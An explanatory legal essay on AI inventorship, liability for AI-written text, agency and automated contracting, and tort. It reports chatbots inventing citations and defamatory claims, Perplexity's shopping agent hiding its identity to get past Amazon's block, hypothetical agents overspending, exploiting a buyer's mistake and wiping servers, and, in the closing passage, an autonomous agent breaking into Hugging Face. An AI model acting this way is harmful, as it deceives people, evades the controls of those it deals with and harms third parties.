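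On 30 July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia gave the only judgment that accepted the whole argument, holding that an AI system could be an inventor and that its owner had the clearest claim to the patent. As IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) points out, the Australian statute lacks the British definition of an inventor as the "actual deviser", which gave him more freedom to accept an AI inventor. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision in April 2022, and the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal. According to IPwars, the High Court differed from the British judges on whether to take Thaler's statements about DABUS at face value.

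India's patent office refused the DABUS application on 15 April 2026. Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) explains that Indian law requires an application to come from the "true and first inventor" or someone with rights from that person. The official who decided the case found that DABUS lacked the legal status to hold or assign such rights or make the necessary declarations, and Thaler's ownership of DABUS's hardware and code did not help his case. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk, in *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026), reports the official's view that recognising AI inventors would require legislation.

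The Indian office also found the container obvious in light of earlier designs, although the British office had not raised this objection in its preliminary examination. Thaler could therefore win the argument about inventors in India and still not get his patent. He has appealed to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to the patent office on 30 July and listed the case for 18 September. Later that month, *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, still described Indian law as requiring a human inventor.

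### A drug that no human conceived

Few applicants will follow Thaler in naming a machine as the inventor. The more common problem is how much a person must contribute to an invention to be honestly named as its inventor, and the USPTO revised its guidance on this on 28 November 2025. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) links the revision to an executive order in which President Trump told agencies to change earlier policies that might hold back American AI.

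The office's previous guidance, from February 2024, borrowed a test that courts use to decide which members of a human team are joint inventors. One factor was whether the person had made a significant contribution. The new guidance drops that test for a person working alone with an AI system. Because the system cannot be a joint inventor, the office asks only whether the person conceived the invention. It now classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and research databases, as tools that may generate ideas for the human who uses them.

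In principle, this is harder for a lone researcher to satisfy, because someone can contribute significantly to an invention without ever having had the complete idea. This may rarely matter in practice, because examiners presume that the named inventors are correct. But they must reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor.

Suppose a researcher at a drug company asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a particular protein without harming the liver. The system proposes a compound that no chemist had considered and a way to make it. A technician makes the compound, and routine tests show that it works.

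The researcher's request was a goal, which is not conception. Reading the answer probably wasn't conception either, although it gave the researcher a complete idea of the compound and the company's lawyers might say that conception happened then. If reading were enough, the inventor would be whoever opened the file first. The USPTO's rule for new plants also weighs against the lawyers' argument, because a person who recognises that a plant is unique and propagates it is not its inventor unless they also helped create it. Intepat suggests asking whether the human's checking involved inventive selection or only routine confirmation. Here it was routine, so under American law the compound probably has no inventor and cannot have a valid patent.

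Small changes to the facts could alter this. If the researcher had specified the core of the molecule and left the system to adjust the rest, the researcher would have a good case for having conceived at least that core. In Germany the original facts might be enough to make the researcher the inventor, because the researcher chose the problem, ran the system and recognised a useful result. The researcher could then truthfully sign the German form but not the American one.

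The company can give up on an American patent for the compound, but competitors may then copy the drug once it is on sale. It could still patent anything its staff did conceive, such as a new way of giving the drug. Alternatively, it can name the researcher as the compound's inventor, and it can expect the patent office to believe this.

### Who answers for a false name

The machine can't be held responsible for a false statement of inventorship, so whoever makes the statement is responsible. In the United States that person is usually the named inventor, who must sign an oath or declaration. The Patent Act requires the declaration to acknowledge that a wilful falsehood is punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison. Thaler told the EPO that he had explained DABUS's role partly because falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions. German law makes the applicant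 responsible for naming the inventor truthfully.

The company that owns the patent risks losing it, because American courts can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor unless the owner corrects the name. If no human conceived the compound, the owner has no correct name to substitute. The researcher may face prosecution for a false declaration, while the company collects the income from the patent for as long as it remains in force.

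Patent offices are unlikely to discover the falsehood. The EPO does not check whether the named person is the inventor, and the British office does not investigate statements that look genuine. Disputes over inventorship normally begin when a colleague or former employer claims the credit, which an AI system will not do. The most likely challenger is a competitor who wants to sell the same drug, and who can demand the researcher's prompts and the system's output in a lawsuit. A valuable drug patent is much more likely to face such scrutiny than a picture registered for copyright, and that risk may deter companies from lying about their most important inventions.

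### The case for AI inventors

Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, wants the law to remove this temptation by letting applicants name the machine. The Artificial Inventor Project argues that although a machine needs no encouragement to invent, the people who build and run it do, and without patents they may keep its discoveries secret. It adds that in medicine, most of the cost comes after discovery, in the trials that show a drug to be safe and effective. A company needs to recover that money whether a chemist or a computer found the molecule.

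The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative, and the UK Supreme Court left the policy to others. Neither response shows that Abbott is wrong about incentives. The cost of drug trials is a strong reason to protect whoever pays for them, but a weaker reason to call a machine an inventor. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe already bar competitors for some years from relying on a company's trial data, without asking who invented the drug. If AI systems make some inventions very cheap to find, patents on them may burden the public with monopolies that nobody needed as an incentive.

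The Project also argues that naming DABUS is honest, because it lets the public know how the invention came about. It says that taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to people who really invent things, though not to the machine. The EPO's Legal Board replied in 2021 that the public has no right to know who the inventor is, since inventors can ask the office to leave their names out, and that an applicant can describe the machine's role elsewhere in the application. The second point looks weaker since the 2026 decision, in which Thaler lost the application because of how he had described the machine's role. Applicants can safely disclose that they used an AI system, but not that it did all the inventing.

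Abbott's proposal would not require DABUS to become a legal person, because the patent would belong to Thaler from the start. It would need a new rule about who gets the patent when there is no human inventor to pass it on. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing said in the Court of Appeal in 2021 that Parliament would have to amend the Act if machines' inventions were to have patents. Parliament could use as a model the copyright rule that gives a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it. A similar patent rule could give the drug company its patent without a false declaration from the researcher, and it would work just as well with the inventor's name left blank on the form.

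## Who answers for what an AI system writes

A text's author usually gets the credit for it and has to answer for it if it is wrong. Copyright and patent law are mainly about credit. Under the human authorship rule, some AI-written texts have no author, but a court can still decide who answers for them. Long before AI, someone other than the author could have to answer for a text. For example, the victim of a libellous letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, even though a reader wrote the letter and owns the copyright.

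### Journals and mathematicians

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author of a paper to accept accountability for all of it. In 2023 it added that a chatbot cannot be an author, because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic publishers, took the same view that year, noting that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Both rules apply however much of the paper the chatbot wrote.

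Mathematicians have a similar norm. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), recommendations based on more than 600 survey replies from mathematicians, describes it as a duty to understand the argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. A person who prompts an AI system may be unable to do any of these.

A week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three the next day, 7 October, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Alex Townsend,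 a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects that more errors will turn up.

OpenAI had already accepted this role. When it released an earlier batch of results, it wrote that its system had generated the arguments but that "we take responsibility for their correctness". Silicon Reckoner's blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the announcement and reports running it through an AI detector, which attributed part of the text to AI. Even if AI did write part of the announcement, the promise is OpenAI's because OpenAI published it.

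It is clear who should withdraw a faulty paper, but credit is harder to settle. The blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* discusses a paper that presents an AI-made result and lists OpenAI as its author. Will Sawin, a Princeton professor, soon improved on the result in his own paper. The post suggests no better way to credit a merged version of the two papers than listing Sawin and OpenAI together.

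But OpenAI's promise covers less than the mathematicians' norm does. A company can correct or withdraw a proof that none of its staff could explain at a seminar. Software can check a proof line by line, as OpenAI's did for the earlier batch, but that doesn't mean anyone understands it. A false theorem also rarely costs anyone money, so its publisher risks only a public correction and some loss of reputation.

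Rules that hold authors accountable have not stopped some authors from submitting text they never checked. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch reports that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article whose author, a high school student, had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying them. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by three editors of one of its own journals after they failed to explain its fake references.

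### The lawyer who signs

The best-known American case on invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions.

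Castel saw nothing improper in using AI for legal research. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. LoDuca had made no inquiry. Castel also found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers could not find them.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It passed 500 entries before the end of 2025, not counting fake citations that nobody noticed. Many entries involve people without a lawyer, whom Rule 11 also covers. The total suggests that fines like Castel's have not been much of a deterrent, though it may also reflect that more people now use AI and more opponents know to check.

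### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the page it linked to said the airline gave no reduction once the trip was over. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

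In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that the claim met all these requirements and awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

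Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the "separate legal entity" wording as the airline's argument, but it is Rivers's summary of that argument.

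The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal person. Air Canada's employees are legal persons, and an employer is generally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) is a weak precedent. In a post to a mailing list for private lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found carelessness without asking what a careful airline would have done to test a chatbot.

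### Google's AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a model writes and Google displays with its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also falsely connected the publisher to other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the source listed first did not mention the publisher.

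On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims about the publisher and its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to harm from the pages it links to, so it has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own content. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

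Google replied that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. A newspaper is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article would correct it. The court added that the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable and would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publisher in this case could not sue the owners of the linked websites, since they had never made the accusation.

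According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight when it held the company responsible for the opinion in the overview, because that opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction.

So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported in June that Google was set to appeal the Munich ruling. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a line of German decisions converging on the same result, including one from Hamm that can go to the Federal Court of Justice. A Berlin ruling of 1 June, described in SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), complicates this. A perfume brand had sued over overviews that recommended cheaper imitations, but the court found no trademark infringement because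 Google was not using the brand name to sell anything of its own and the overviews stayed close to the linked results. A company can therefore display an AI text without adopting it for every legal purpose.

### The radio host who lost

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and according to the ABA Journal, Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on 19 May 2025.

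Cason gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. One was that the text had no defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read its warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

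Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's answer that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. Cason wanted evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had none. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

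### Why the results differ

| | *Moffatt* | Munich | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Violation of a company's personality rights | Defamation |
| Fault | Required and found | Not required | Required but not proved |
| Effect on readers | Moffatt relied on the answer | An ordinary reader would take it as a self-contained answer | A reader in Riehl's position would have doubted it |
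| Loss | C$650.88 | Not required | None |
| Result | Damages | Injunction | Claim dismissed |

The publishers in Munich had the easiest task because they only wanted Google to stop. German law would have required them to prove fault if they had claimed damages. The same accusation might also have succeeded in Georgia, because a similar overview still appeared on 10 February after their lawyer had complained to Google on 2 February. That is better evidence of carelessness than anything Walters had.

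Walters would have had a better chance in Munich, where he would not have needed to prove negligence or loss. In England he would probably have lost again. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) notes that English law requires serious harm to a claimant's reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

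The decisions also disagree about warnings. Cason gave weight to OpenAI's disclaimers, and Goldman observes that there is little point in bringing a defamation claim if disclaimers are enough to defeat it. Cason's reasoning was narrower, because it depended on how much Riehl knew. A warning is weaker protection when the reader ignores it and someone else is harmed. Tedone expects readers to trust AI answers more as the answers improve, which would make the result in *Walters* harder to repeat.

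In all three cases, the company that had offered the system to the public had to defend the text. Cason judged OpenAI by the standard of a publisher, and dismissed the claim because Walters could not prove his case. The same approach explains the fine in *Mata*, where the lawyers had adopted ChatGPT's text by filing it. If Riehl had printed the accusation against Walters, he would have become a publisher of it too.

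### Text that nobody read

The rule is simple to apply to LoDuca, because his signature meant he had checked the filing, and failing to read the cases was itself the breach. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because no one at OpenAI read the reply to Riehl before he did, and no one could read every reply. A claimant who has to prove fault must therefore show it in how the company designed, tested or supervised the system.

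Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the law should treat a company's AI-written summaries as if it had hired people to write them. Otherwise, he argues, companies would replace writers with AI partly to escape liability. He calculates that Google's AI overviews produce 16,000 errors a second. That figure is probably too high, because he assumes every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of it would be far too many for people to check.

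His comparison shows a gap in the law of countries where liability requires fault. If a newspaper reporter makes up a claim that someone embezzled money, the reporter is at fault and the newspaper is liable for it. If a chatbot makes up the same claim, there is no reporter to be at fault, so the victim has to prove that the company itself was careless. A company can therefore reduce its liability by replacing the reporter with software, even though it remains the publisher.

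The Munich court avoided this problem because an injunction did not require fault. It also thought that Google could check overviews against the pages they draw on, using automated controls if necessary. That is reasonable for a summary with listed sources, but a chatbot that answers without consulting sources has nothing comparable to check its answer against. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. If it does not, some people will read a false accusation before anyone has a duty to correct it.

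The rule also works only if the victim can find the publisher. Suppose someone sets up an AI agent to run a blog under an invented name and then stops looking at it. The agent writes that a local builder cheats his customers. The person who set up the blog is the natural defendant, and never having read the post would be a poor excuse. If the builder cannot trace that person, he can turn only to the company that hosts the blog and the developer of the model. In Europe, the host generally has to act once it knows that a post is unlawful, so a complaint may get the accusation removed. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects the host, and the developer can argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody has shown it was careless.

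## Legal agent: contracts and decisions made by AI systems

Suppose a firm's AI agent agrees to buy office supplies at five times the going price. An American court will probably treat the deal as the firm's own because software made it. If an employee had made the deal, a court would apply the law of agency. The firm may have to pay either way, but its defences would differ.

### How an agent binds a principal

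The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

Suppose a firm tells its office manager to spend up to $500 on paper from a wholesaler. If she spends $400, the firm must pay because she has what lawyers call actual authority, meaning she reasonably believes that the firm wants the purchase. If she spends $2,000, the firm must still pay if she has apparent authority, meaning the firm led the wholesaler to think she could spend that much, for example by giving her a title that usually carries such powers. Otherwise the firm can refuse the paper or approve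 the purchase afterwards. If it refuses, the wholesaler can generally sue the manager, because someone who makes a deal on someone else's behalf implicitly promises that she has the authority to do so.

The manager must also follow the firm's instructions, take reasonable care, and avoid profiting at the firm's expense. If the wholesaler pays her a secret commission, the firm can claim it.

### Why a program is a tool

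Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. The American Law Institute therefore treats a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. Software would also fit the Restatement's definitions badly, because an agent has to consent to act for the principal, and actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants. Software may become very good at working out what its user wants, but that would not mean it had consented to owe the user any duties.

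If the program is a tool, whatever it agrees to is the firm's own act, and the question of authority doesn't arise. Even if the firm had typed a $500 limit into the program's instructions, the wholesaler never saw it and, in law, was dealing with the firm itself. The firm is worse off than if it had sent the office manager, because it cannot argue that the purchase was unauthorised. If a court did release the firm, the wholesaler would have no manager to sue instead.

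The firm can still argue that it made a mistake. A contract generally does not bind someone who was mistaken about one of its basic terms if the other side knew about the mistake. The law of mistake gives people who make contracts through software some of the protection that limits on authority give people who use human agents.

### Contracts that no human has read

Courts had accepted automated contracts well before modern AI. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by keeping it ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 the High Court in London held that insurers had agreed to policies that software issued according to the insurers' criteria, even if they did not yet know about them.

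American statutes expressly recognize contracts formed by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without an individual's review) can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

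An electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. The E-SIGN Act leaves courts to decide when an electronic agent's action is attributable to someone. The state act lets individuals undo a mistake they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 boxes instead of 10, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. That rule does not help a firm whose own software made the mistake.

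In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human took part in making it. An automated system's action counts as that of the person using the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

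If this rule applied to the office-supplies deal, the wholesaler would probably lose, because it should have realised that few buyers would knowingly pay five times the going price. The firm would have a weaker case if it had seen its agent overpay before. But the model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it leaves each country free to regulate the design and use of automated systems separately.

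### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. On 19 April 2017 the software sold 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 10 bitcoin each. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin in total.

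The trades resulted from an oversight at Quoine, which placed most of the orders that kept its own market active. Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords without updating the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders for ether, and the existing ones gradually ran out.

Quoine's platform then calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had written most of its software, had included a fallback price so that the software could keep running when it found too few orders to work from. He had first set this at "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10.

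Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's terms, under which a filled order was irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two traders had believed they were buying at around the market price.

The court held that the programs had formed valid contracts and found no mistake about their terms. The traders had been wrong about the circumstances in which they would be buying, which is normally a buyer's own risk. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the court asked what Boonen had known when he wrote the program, because no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. B2C2 could have lost if he had known, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the program's offer, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake.

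The trial judge had found that Boonen never saw a real possibility of anyone trading at the fallback price and had chosen it mainly to keep the software running. The judge called Boonen's programming opportunistic but not sinister. Quoine was therefore liable for cancelling the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority called a similar approach "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not kept a right to review the results. That fairly describes what they agreed to, but it is hard to believe that either side, if asked beforehand, would have accepted a price 250 times too high as part of the bargain.

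### When no programmer chose the price

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so it made sense to ask him why. An AI agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input. The people who trained the model will never have thought about the terms of a particular deal, so asking what they knew about it would not help a court.

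The Singapore Court of Appeal left some room to treat other kinds of software differently. It would also consider what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract was made. A user who watches an AI agent exploit someone's mistake and lets it continue could therefore lose the contract, which makes it safer not to watch. Legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had warned that considering only what a party knew at the time of contracting would protect everyone who trades through software from claims of mistake. Considering the programmer's knowledge solves this problem only where a programmer anticipated the kind of deal that followed.

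Suppose the wholesaler also uses an AI agent, which logs that the buyer's software has misread the price but completes the sale anyway. If a human sales agent had done this, agency law would normally treat the agent's knowledge as the wholesaler's, and the buyer could escape the contract. But the court's test depends on what the programmer or the person running the software knew, and neither knew about this sale. A business could therefore gain from replacing its sales staff with software, much as a publisher can by replacing a reporter with a chatbot.

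A court could treat the information in the log as the wholesaler's knowledge. Under Mance's approach, or UNCITRAL's, it would instead ask what a reasonable person in the wholesaler's position would have realised. That would be simpler, because the court would not have to decide whether software can know anything. It would also be less certain, since a price 250 times too high is an obvious error but a price 30 per cent too high may just be a bad deal.

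### A shopper the shop has banned

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant's visits as coming from an AI agent, because the label would have allowed Amazon to block them. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

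Amazon won at first. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon on 9 March 2026, relying on the 2016 case *Power Ventures*. In that case, a company sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held the company liable, which suggested that a user's permission was not enough.

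In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), decided on 4 August, the Ninth Circuit reversed Chesney's order. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court reasoned that the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping to commit a crime. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

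The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a shop's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. Amazon can still regulate agents through its terms of service, and a customer who used an agent against those terms would be breaking a contract. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, or if it exercised more control.

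The court's reasoning is weakest on who controls the Assistant. A user may type only "buy detergent", and Perplexity's servers then direct the Assistant around the site. Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's. The court's main answer was that sending instructions is not the same as entering Amazon's computers. That is a reasonable reading of an anti-hacking law, but a poor reason to hold the user responsible for everything the Assistant does.

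### The company behind the screening tool

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants want to hold Workday, which sells hiring software, responsible for what that software does. Many employers use it to manage applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and employers rejected him every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley's case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin's ruling is consistent with the Restatement because the possible agent is Workday, a company, and not its software.

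Lin was assuming that Mobley's allegations were true, and the case has not yet reached trial. In 2026 she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them.

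This defence could work against Workday. Agency requires the principal's control, so the more the employers controlled the screening, the more Workday looks like their agent. Workday's better argument is that employers made the decisions themselves and delegated nothing. To test that, a court would need to know how often recruiters looked at applications the software had ranked low.

### An AI minister in Albania

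In September 2025 Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes its intended job as overseeing the award of public contracts, as part of a campaign against corruption. A company can use software to make contracts because the contracts bind the company. This arrangement is harder to apply to a minister, because the office carries legal powers and constitutions usually have rules about who can hold it.

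Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the decrees created a new kind of ministry without a legal basis. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the court held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

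The court published its reasons a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Diella is a program with no legal capacity or rights. The court regarded it as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. The court also found that it was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The constitutional rules on who may be a minister therefore did not apply to it, and the court had no appointment to review. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

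Prime Minister Edi Rama, whom the decree makes responsible for Diella, treated it in much the same way in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Diella gave its first speech to members during Rama's own speaking time.

The court's ruling helps a company that loses a bid for a public contract. Since Diella has no public powers, a human official or public body has to make the award, and the company can challenge that decision. But the ruling does not stop officials from approving whatever the system recommends. The government can also keep calling Diella a minister while avoiding the checks that apply to real ministers, such as conflict-of-interest rules. Those checks matter for the people who build and run the system, and Startmag reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators.

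### Loyalty without a person

Some scholars want to apply the duties of agency law to AI systems without making them legal persons. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about how to make software follow incomplete instructions, but much less about an agent's loyalty or the outsiders it deals with. Agency law has rules for both. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify similar problems, including agents that know more than their principals and have wide discretion.

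One objection to imposing duties on software is that nobody can enforce them, because software has no assets or pay to lose. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make huge numbers of decisions very quickly and for reasons people cannot interpret.

This is a good reason not to place the duties on the program, but they could fall on the company that supplies it, which has money and can change the software. Suppose a developer takes a fee from a wholesaler for steering customers' shopping agents towards the wholesaler's products. A human buyer who took such a fee would owe it to her employer. A statute could make the developer hand the fee over to the customer, or forbid it unless the customer consents. A statute could also make the developer pay the difference when an agent ignores a spending limit. This would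 replace the claim a wholesaler would have against an office manager who exceeded her authority.

Some kinds of disloyalty would be harder to deal with. An agent might favour one supplier because of patterns in its training data, even if no one chose this or profited from it. A duty of loyalty would probably not cover that, though a duty to test the software carefully might. Agency law also forbids an agent from acting for both sides of a deal without their consent. A strict version of this rule would block many ordinary purchases if it applied whenever the buyer's and seller's agents ran on the same company's model, so lawmakers would probably have to settle for requiring disclosure.

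Even well-designed duties of this kind would protect only the user, because an agent owes loyalty to its principal and not to strangers. They would not protect the company whose servers the office-supplies agent wiped.

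## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The company whose servers the office-supplies agent wiped has no contract with the firm or the developer. To recover its repair costs it has to rely on tort law, which decides when someone who harms a stranger must pay. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does the harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Applied to the servers, his argument goes:

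1. No human controlled or foresaw what the agent did.
2. Liability requires control or foresight.
3. So no human is liable for the servers.

Matthias reasoned that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine knows how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes on the risk. A learning machine acquires behaviour that neither of them chose or can predict. He thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

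He meant this to cover both moral responsibility and legal liability, but the second premise is more plausible for blame than for compensation, because tort law sometimes makes people pay for harm they neither controlled nor foresaw. The first premise is an empirical claim, and the best-documented case so far is an accident at OpenAI.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people, runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

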